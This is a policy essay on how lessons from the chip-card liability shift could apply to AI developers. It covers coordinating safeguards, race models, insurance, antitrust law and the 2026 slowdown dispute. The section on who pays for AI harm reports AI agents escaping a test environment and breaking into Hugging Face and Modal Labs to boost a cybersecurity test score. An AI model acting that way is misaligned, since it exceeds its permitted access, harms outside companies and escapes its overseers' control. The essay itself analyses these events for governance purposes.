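Liability for fraud encourages upgrades only if it falls on the least secure party. About 80 percent of the fraud committed outside the EU on EU cards took place in the United States, according to a Europol assessment cited by Kreditwesen in 2011. American shops still had little reason to convert to chip cards, because European issuers bore those losses.

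### What happened in the United States

Visa announced in August 2011 that American shops would face a liability shift from October 2015, and other networks set similar dates. No American law required the chip, and the industry made no joint promise like the SEPA Cards Framework. The United States is therefore a better test of a liability shift than Europe, where the shift operated alongside the banks' own deadline.

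American shops and banks upgraded quickly. The number of shop locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, or about 80 percent of storefronts, according to Visa (2019). The Kansas City Fed briefing found that the share of in-person card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5 percent in 2015 to nearly 90 percent by 2022, excluding prepaid cards. The chip was a mature technology by then, which must have helped, but changing who paid for fraud seems to have been enough to get most shops to buy terminals.

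The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards were 62 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 across all American merchants, and 87 percent lower at those that had fully upgraded. Losses at the remaining merchants must have fallen by less than 62 percent, which is consistent with thieves moving to them.

The Kansas City Fed's figures cover only debit cards but run to 2021. On networks that traditionally used PINs, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa's and Mastercard's, it fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 by 2021. By then, merchants on those networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud of all kinds, and issuers 4.3 cents. The shift changed who paid for fraud and what equipment they bought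 more reliably than it reduced fraud.

Visa gave petrol stations longer to prepare, originally until October 2017 to convert their pumps. In December 2016 it postponed the liability shift to October 2020, and its *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* explained that suitable equipment was not ready. During the pandemic, it moved the date again, to 17 April 2021 (Visa, 2020). In the meantime, issuers bore most of the losses from cards that thieves had copied at pumps (Krebs on Security, 2016).

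Visa still monitored counterfeit fraud at the pumps of each station and let issuers pass the losses back to the acquirer where fraud was excessive. This was a sensible temporary measure because it put pressure on the worst stations without punishing every owner for a shortage of equipment. Visa also had little need to hurry, since pumps accounted for only about 1.3 percent of American payment fraud, according to a Visa estimate reported by Digital Transactions.

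A penalty large enough to change behaviour also creates pressure to reduce it, and the networks softened the rule for shops too. In mid-2016, some stopped making merchants that had not yet upgraded pay for counterfeit payments below a set amount, or limited how many such payments on one card an issuer could charge back.

### When a date is enough

A simple game shows when a shared deadline needs a penalty behind it. Suppose two AI companies are each considering a safeguard that costs 10. The safeguard is worth 14 to a company if its rival also adopts it, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry more, and 2 if the rival does not. A company that adopts it therefore nets 4 if its rival does too and −8 if its rival does not. A company that does not adopt it nets 0 either way.

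This is an assurance game. A company should adopt if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will, because 14 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 10. A date that both companies believe in can give them that confidence.

Now suppose that if only one company adopts the safeguard, it loses customers worth 5 to the other. Customers might leave because the safeguard makes the model slower or causes it to refuse some legitimate requests.

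| | Company's choice | Rival adopts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No customers move | Adopt | 4 | −8 |
| | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| A lone holdout takes 5 | Adopt | 4 | −13 |
| | Hold back | 5 | 0 |

Each company now does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival adopts the safeguards, and 0 instead of −13 if the rival doesn't. Both companies would still prefer that both adopt, which gives them 4 each, than that neither does, which gives them 0 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A deadline alone fails because a company that is certain its rival will comply gains 1 by cheating.

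A charge of 1 for holding back cancels that gain, so a slightly higher charge can keep an existing agreement in place. Starting an agreement is much harder. A company that expects its rival to hold back loses 13 by adopting, so it would go first only if the charge were above 13.

Between these two figures, the companies are again in an assurance game. With a charge of 4, a company should adopt if it sees at least a 75 percent chance that its rival will, and with a charge of 7 the threshold falls to 50 percent. A credible deadline can therefore make up for a modest penalty. The same percentages apply if a company that holds out alone pays the charge to the one that adopted, much as the liability shift moves a loss from a bank that has upgraded to an acquirer that has not.

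### Who pays when an AI model does harm

This kind of rule suits card fraud because each loss is a sum of money tied to a particular payment, and the card schemes' contracts bind both parties. Harm from AI often lacks all three features.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed also happened during testing.

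The Hugging Face breach had consequences for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause training its models. But the companies whose systems the agents entered had no say in OpenAI's safeguards. No equivalent of a card scheme existed to make OpenAI pay for any losses, so a victim would have to negotiate compensation or sue.

These were the easier cases, since the developer knew whose agents were responsible. When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model they used. If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer may not know either.

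Displaced misuse also differs from displaced fraud in that it can benefit the company it moves to. A thief who moves to the slow acquirer's shops leaves that acquirer with a larger bill. But if four AI developers refuse to help a would-be hacker and a fifth agrees, the fifth gains a paying customer. It loses nothing by having the weakest safeguards unless someone traces the attack back to its model. The pressure that British banks put on shops is therefore missing for misuse filters, and a joint upgrade would have to create it.

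Safeguards differ in what they require a developer to give up. Protecting model weights mainly inconveniences the company's own researchers. A filter affects customers directly, because it will sometimes block a biologist with a legitimate question. In the game, a developer that protects its weights may give up 10 but lose no customers, while one that adds a filter or delays a release also risks losing the 5.

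### Which game the developers are in

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but slowing down alone is also a mistake in an assurance game. The petition leaves open whether a company would still refuse to slow down if it knew that its rivals would.

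Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 gives some further evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that promise. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

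Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also promises that the company will follow those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

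One would expect a company in an assurance game to make such a conditional promise. But the promise requires little of the company while the condition remains unmet, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make it too, to encourage its rivals to go first.

One detail of the policy does suggest that weight protection is an assurance game. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each would then have fewer attackers to guard against, so protecting the weights would become cheaper as more companies joined.

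Companies can adopt some safeguards without an agreement. In May 2025, Anthropic independently activated its third level of protection, which includes filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security for model weights. When announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had done this "at reasonable costs", but warned that some of the protections at higher levels might be impossible without collective action. The case for a joint deadline is therefore strongest for safeguards more demanding than those the leading companies already use.

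### Two models of rival developers

Two economic models from late 2026 describe how far rival companies would restrain themselves. They cover the speed of development rather than particular safeguards, but they show how large a penalty might have to be and when none would be needed.

Gan considers three companies during a period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching that final level earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6 percent.

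The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore estimates how much competitive pressure would be needed to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that real developers are racing.

That pressure is very large. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 for a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The three companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.0025. A racing company would need a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. That prize corresponds to the payoff of 5 that a lone holdout gets in the simple game.

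Gan also calculates that if one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

The common rule in this comparison drastically cuts research, to 0.06 percent of computing power. If the companies could delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. The gap between racing and the common rule also depends on how dangerous the race is. If Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe from racing instead of 75 percent, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

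In Gan's main version, each of the three companies spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety. When Gan raises this to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the companies also race harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. A joint upgrade of safeguards could lose some of its benefit in the same way if developers treated better protection as a reason to go faster.

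In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and each firm can either keep pace with it or race ahead. A firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's, and the risk of disaster begins once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

The maximum speed of development is 1, and safety advances at speed *g*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Restraint can last only if the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth the firms would get if both raced. If the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, it is no longer stable for both firms to always race, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

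In one of their examples, *g* is ½, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, racing and restraint are both stable, and a common date could help the firms settle on restraint.

In this middle range, the firms can enforce restraint themselves. Each moves only as fast as safety allows as long as the other does too, and if either goes faster, both race from then on. The threat of a dangerous race deters them in place of a fine.

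This threat is weaker when a firm can hide its progress. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may notice a secret race only after a delay. If the delay is a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cheating firm will have a lead worth six months of full-speed work by the time its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. At lower levels it fails even with a very short delay, and at higher levels it survives however long the delay is.

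The argument for self-enforcement depends on the disaster hurting both firms. That is plausible for a catastrophe, but much less so for a break-in at a hospital. The threat to respond in kind also suits agreements about speed better than agreements about safeguards. If one company dropped its filter against help with biological weapons, a rival that dropped its own in response would mainly hurt the public.

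### Substitutes for the liability shift

Tort law, which lets people sue those whose conduct harmed them, could come closest to the card rule for AI developers. After the cutover, a developer without the required safeguard would pay for any harm the safeguard was meant to prevent, even if the victim could not prove carelessness. A developer that had the safeguard would be liable only under the ordinary rules. A draft bill in Congress would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

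Such a rule would work best for break-ins by a developer's own agents, where the parties can often identify the agent, the victim and the cost of repairs. It would do less about misuse, which is hard to trace. It would also be weak against very large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a disaster cost ten times what the developer was worth, others would bear nine-tenths of the loss, and the threat of being sued would reflect only the remaining tenth.

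Insurance might deal with part of this problem. An insurer can charge a careless customer more, inspect its precautions or refuse to cover it. But insurance also makes carelessness less costly for the customer, so it could increase or reduce carelessness overall. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could reduce harm from frontier AI, though only with help from lawmakers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

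Insurance gives developers a stronger reason to adopt safeguards when policies cover larger losses. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a safeguard lowers the chance of a full claim from 2 to 1 percent a year. The insurer's expected costs fall by $10 million a year, so it can offer a discount of about that much. If the safeguard costs the developer $50 million a year in lost sales, the developer will skip it and pay the higher premium. The discount would cover that cost only if the policy's limit were at least $5 billion.

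Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance that is narrow and deep, covering the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude but not routine accidents. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned and that insured nobody else, since such an insurer would have little independence. Ideally, a few major developers would jointly own a specialised insurer, known as a mutual.

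A mutual insurer would resemble Visa and Mastercard when banks owned them. A claim against one member would cost all of them money, so each would have a reason to care about the others' safeguards. The members could agree that any member that missed the deadline would pay a higher premium or lose its cover. If the law required cover, losing it could stop a company from operating, a much stronger incentive than any discount.

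Premiums would be hard to set because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to base them on. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged box-ticking. He also doubts that a mutual of this kind would form without a legal requirement.

Buyers could apply pressure sooner. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its computer systems would suffer if the agent deleted its records, so it has good reason to insist on monitoring. From the agreed date, large customers could refuse to renew contracts with developers that had not passed an audit. In the simple game, the threat of losing contracts worth slightly more than 1 would be enough to keep an agreement in place.

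But buyers mostly pay for their own protection. The same bank gains little from a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a virus, and may prefer a model that refuses fewer questions. A government could make the full standard a condition of its contracts, since it has an interest in the public's safety as well as its own. The effect would depend on how much each developer wanted the contracts.

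Buyers' requirements and liability could both penalise a developer that is late to start monitoring agents. Misuse filters are the hardest case, because buyers don't demand them and victims can seldom trace the harm. Compulsory insurance might help by making the filter a condition of cover, so the penalty for lacking one would not depend on tracing an attack.

### Do developers need another penalty?

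One objection is that the market already rewards careful developers. Trout accepts this for accidents that harm a product's own users, because customers will avoid a product they think is dangerous. A major accident could also damage the whole industry, as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979, so every developer has some reason to prevent one.

AI developers have sometimes followed each other's safeguards even though no rule penalized those that didn't. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top" and says that this part of its plan worked.

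Anthropic had expected that a model reaching a dangerous level of capability would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had reached that level, so its public case for action was weak. Other companies copied the less demanding protections, and Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, which was to pause.

A shared reputation is also a weaker incentive than it sounds. If an accident at one of three equal companies hurts all three equally, the company responsible bears only a third of the damage to the industry but saves the full cost of the safeguard it left out.

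An accident damages a developer's reputation only if people hear about it. OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into other companies, and had to answer for it. A developer that kept a similar incident secret would have protected its reputation better, at least until somebody found out.

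## Keeping an agreement among competitors lawful

Competition law limits what AI developers may agree on when they adopt a safeguard together, because they are competitors. The United States and the EU generally allow common security standards, but an agreement to develop new models more slowly is legally much riskier. In September 2026 four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had made such an agreement.

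### What competitors may not agree on

Suppose the shoe shop and a rival agree to charge at least €40 for the same pair of shoes. Neither has to worry that the other will undercut it, so customers pay more. An agreement to stock fewer shoes would also raise prices by making shoes scarcer. If AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, their subscribers get less for the same price.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss, and people who fix prices can go to prison. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

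Neither rule requires a signed contract, and a court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do. A company that decides alone to add a safeguard or delay a model has not made an agreement. But in an assurance game, each company acts because it expects the others to act, and the promises that create this expectation are also evidence of an agreement. If a developer offers to adopt a safeguard on the condition that four named rivals do the same, and all four accept, they have probably made an agreement, and whether it is lawful depends on its content.

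A case about diesel cars shows which kinds of technical cooperation the Commission allows. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. In 2021 the Commission found that they had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' common design for the tank's filler neck.

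The agreement on tanks limited how well each company would clean its exhaust. An AI standard should set a minimum level of protection that any developer can exceed. If the standard lets at most 50 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the model weights, any developer should be free to set a lower limit, such as 10.

An AI agreement should also leave developers free to introduce a safeguard before the agreed date. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to install smog-control equipment only on uniform dates, so that none of them would get ahead. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. An AI agreement should therefore require a safeguard "by 1 July 2027" rather than "on 1 July 2027", so that a developer that is ready in March can go first and advertise that it did.

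### The rule of reason

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which asks whether an agreement does more harm than good to competition. The Supreme Court described the rule's three steps in *Ohio v. American Express*, a 2018 case about a card network's rules for shops. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

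A customer who sued over the cap on outgoing data would have trouble with the first step, showing harm to competition, because the developers would still compete on price, quality and release dates. Even if the customer showed harm, the developers could reply that businesses find it easier to compare and trust models that meet a known standard. An agreement to release no new models for a year would harm competition so obviously that a court might condemn it without going through the steps.

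A safety motive alone does not make such an agreement lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the defence assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who thinks this decision arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, developers that agreed to slow down could not defend themselves by citing economic models in which racing leads to catastrophe.

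Companies can also misuse a genuine safety standard. In 1980, producers of steel tubing for electrical wires paid for people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic tubing in its electrical code. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the association's role in writing safety rules did not shield the steel producer in the case from liability.

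Two federal laws reduce the antitrust risk of joint research and standards work. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of their agreement owe only the actual loss if someone later sues and wins. If six developers gave this notice for joint research on detecting stolen model weights, a plaintiff who proved a loss of $10 million would collect that amount instead of triple damages of $30 million. But the Act generally does not protect limits on the partners' other research, so it would not cover an agreement to slow each company's own work on new models.

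A 2004 law gives similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards, if their procedures are open, balance different interests, aim for consensus and allow appeals. It does not protect the companies that take part. If the six developers wrote a standard through such a body, the body would be safer from large damages, but the developers would still depend on the rule of reason.

### Official support did not exempt the banks

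Europe's banks had strong official backing when they agreed to move to chip cards. The Commission and the ECB both wanted SEPA, and ECB observers attended the EPC's meetings on cards. The Commission took no action against the chip deadline. It is hard to see who would have complained, since anyone could read the EMV specifications and build a terminal that met them.

The Commission did act against the same industry over prices. When a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the customer's bank a fee, and Mastercard set a default fee for cross-border payments in Europe. In December 2007 the Commission found that the default fee restricted competition, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2014. The banks were allowed to share a chip standard but not to have their card network set a common fee for the payments made with it.

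In September 2011 the Commission also opened a formal investigation into a standard the EPC was developing for online payments, which would let a customer pay a web shop directly from a bank account. The Commission was concerned that the standard could keep out new firms and payment providers that no bank controlled. With fewer alternatives, web shops and their customers might pay more. The EPC later stopped work on the standard. The Commission closed the case in June 2013 without finding that anyone had broken the law, but said it would keep watching the market.

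The case is a warning about who gets to write a standard. Banks were writing one that their non-bank competitors would have to use, and large AI developers could do something similar, even with good intentions. Suppose their standard required every developer to be able to cut off a user who keeps asking for help with a virus. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because its users run the model themselves. The rule may have a sound safety reason, but it would also remove a group of low-priced competitors, who would have reason to complain.

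The liability shift probably did more than any other part of the card industry's design to make companies comply, but in the United States it also led to an expensive lawsuit. In 2016 a group of merchants sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, alleging that the networks had conspired to shift fraud losses onto shops in the same way and in the same month, October 2015. The networks denied it, but the case lasted for years, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard agreed to pay nearly $200 million to settle. No court decided that a common date for a penalty was illegal.

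Government approval is a weak defence unless the law requires the conduct. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices and said that tacit approval by federal officials would not have given them immunity. EU law likewise holds companies responsible for an anticompetitive agreement that a public authority merely encouraged. The White House Accord is voluntary, so President Trump's signature probably gives the companies little protection for anything they agree at its regular meetings.

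### How the waiver dispute began

The dispute over AI began on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier developers published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these were meant to slow development if it ever became necessary. The signatories included senior executives, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, Axios reported.

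The petition was fairly safe legally because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that American competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition between them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained, two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

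1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

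The second step combines common safety standards, which resemble the chip card, with limits on the rate of progress, which resemble the carmakers' agreement on tanks. The law treats the two very differently. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. Governments would only have to permit these conversations, not join them.

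*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published at 10 a.m. and his rivals answered the same day. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised evaluators the same access. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

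On 14 September Altman said his company would not hold off until it had an antitrust exemption or a new law. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. "Moat-digging" means building an advantage that keeps competitors out. Law360 describes the request as a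 broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had requested. The administration's objection may therefore not apply to the narrower waiver.

By November Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI may take over the development of its successors. This approach avoids much of the competition-law problem, because if Congress sets the limits, each developer can comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

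### The lawsuit

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent other customers, and they seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. They say the slowdown would reduce what consumers get for their paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

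The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also treat his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Stan points out that they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

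The companies have some obvious replies to these allegations. Several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it. The public statements contain no speed, date or list of delayed models, and Hassabis said the details remained open. American courts don't allow a conspiracy claim to proceed on similar behaviour alone. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which is difficult unless they can identify an improvement they would otherwise have received.

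Lehane's remark may be more damaging than the posts, because it describes actual work among three of the defendants. That work would be easy to defend if the three were comparing ways to detect a break-in by an AI agent, but not if they were discussing when to release their next models. News outlets had reported no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

### Is an exemption necessary?

The argument for legal cover is mainly that companies fear being sued. A company's lawyers may forbid a useful conversation because they can't be sure a court would find it lawful, and losing could mean paying three times the damages of millions of subscribers. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposes an exemption, accepts that leaving the law alone may discourage cooperation that would be good for competition. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration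 between competitors, which had given companies some idea of what was allowed. *Buist* followed Amodei's essay quickly, which suggests that the fear is reasonable.

Opponents suspect that an exemption would mostly help the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the proposal may be sincere but argues that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading developers. A company three months ahead has a clear interest in an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structured safety talks instead.

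Existing law probably leaves room for such talks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Some developers have already cooperated without a waiver. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats in frontier AI.

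The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about agreements to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. One warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts answered, so their arguments are useful but don't show how common each view is in the profession.

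The two sides are partly arguing about different agreements. The case for exempting a common security standard looks weak, because existing law already allows most of what the developers would need. They probably do need legal cover to agree on the pace of development. But an exemption would let the companies choose that pace themselves, whereas a law could set the limits directly.

The EU cannot grant the kind of waiver Amodei wants because, as Constantin notes, it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of Article 101. A restrictive agreement is lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. The Commission can issue an informal guidance letter on a new question. Its guidelines include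 a safe harbour for sustainability standards, but none for AI safety.

### A procedure for a cautious designer

The developers' best legal protection is to keep their discussions narrow. They should write down which safeguard they are discussing and discuss nothing else. The table gives examples of what might fall inside and outside that limit.

| Safeguard | Safer to agree on | Riskier to agree on |
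|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | A limit on data leaving the servers | A limit on the size of new models |
| Misuse filter | How many test attacks it must block | The price of access to a less restricted model |
| Monitoring of agents | Which commands need a person's approval | A common surcharge to pay for monitoring |
| Testing before release | What the tests must show | A minimum delay before release |

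Testing before release is the hardest of the four to keep lawful, because any test takes time. A standard that states the required result lets an efficient developer finish in a week, whereas a fixed delay of sixty days holds every developer back equally and looks much more like an agreement on how quickly to release.

Any developer that meets published conditions should be able to join, including smaller companies and those that release open-weight models. Customers and independent researchers should have votes too, since a committee of rivals can easily overlook the people its decisions would harm. Nobody should be able to win a vote by packing the meeting with supporters, as the steel producers did. Companies that don't join should be free to use the standard on the same terms as members.

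A neutral convenor should run the meetings. The EU took roughly this approach with its code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from developers and many others. A convenor can also collect facts that the companies should not tell one another. Suppose the slowest developer needs eighteen months to install new server hardware and the fastest needs four. If they compared schedules directly, each would learn about its rivals' plans. Instead, each can tell the convenor in confidence, and the convenor can propose a date without revealing who needed the time.

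The convenor should publish the agenda, the minutes and the reasons for each decision. A competition lawyer should attend and stop any discussion of prices, customers, release dates or models in development. Details that would help an attacker can stay out of the published minutes, but the full record should be available to the authorities. The six companies in the White House Accord could adopt these rules for their regular meetings.

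Penalties need the same care. If the members agreed to cut off a late developer's access to computing power, they would be organising a boycott of a competitor, which is among the legally riskiest things rivals can do together. A safer approach is for an independent auditor to publish who has passed and for each customer and insurer to decide alone how to respond. This makes the penalty less certain, and it may not put enough pressure on developers to adopt a safeguard that drives away many of their customers.

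Before the date takes effect, the developers should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the plan and ask the Commission for guidance. Neither would settle whether the agreement is lawful. The Justice Department can change its position, and its letter does not bind American states or private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist*. A standard that is lawful when the developers adopt it can also become a problem later if only the largest companies can afford to comply.

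## Checking progress and ending the old method

Once developers have agreed on a safeguard and a date, someone has to check that they are keeping to both. Europe's central banks could track the spread of chip cards through figures that the banking industry's own association collected every quarter. Outsiders see much less of an AI developer's systems. An upgrade is also incomplete while the old method still works. The banks handled that part badly, because they set a date for adding the chip but none for removing the magnetic stripe.

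### How the central banks followed the chip

Every quarter the EPC collected data on how many cards, shop terminals and cash machines could use the chip. The ECB published indicators based on these data on its website. According to the Bundesbank, both the Eurosystem and the EPC regularly used indicators to measure progress. The ECB's report of October 2010 also reviewed the milestones for 2009 and 2010 and set new ones up to the end of 2013, so people could notice a delay well before a final deadline.

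Cards were easy to count because each one either had an EMV chip or did not. But the count included cards with static data authentication, a cheap method that left them open to copying by criminals for offline payments. The ECB wanted these cards banned "as soon as possible", yet its indicator counted them the same as more secure cards.

A chip card payment at a chip terminal could still use the magnetic stripe, so the ECB also began to track the share of transactions that used the chip from start to finish. This share was a better measure of how much protection customers were getting.

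Such figures were fairly easy to check because the issuer, the acquirer and the card scheme each have a record of the same payment. A bank that exaggerated its progress risked being caught when its records were compared with the others'. Cardholders also complain about payments they did not make, so the ECB could compare the spread of the chip with losses from fraud. With AI, usually only the developer has the full record.

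### What to count at an AI developer

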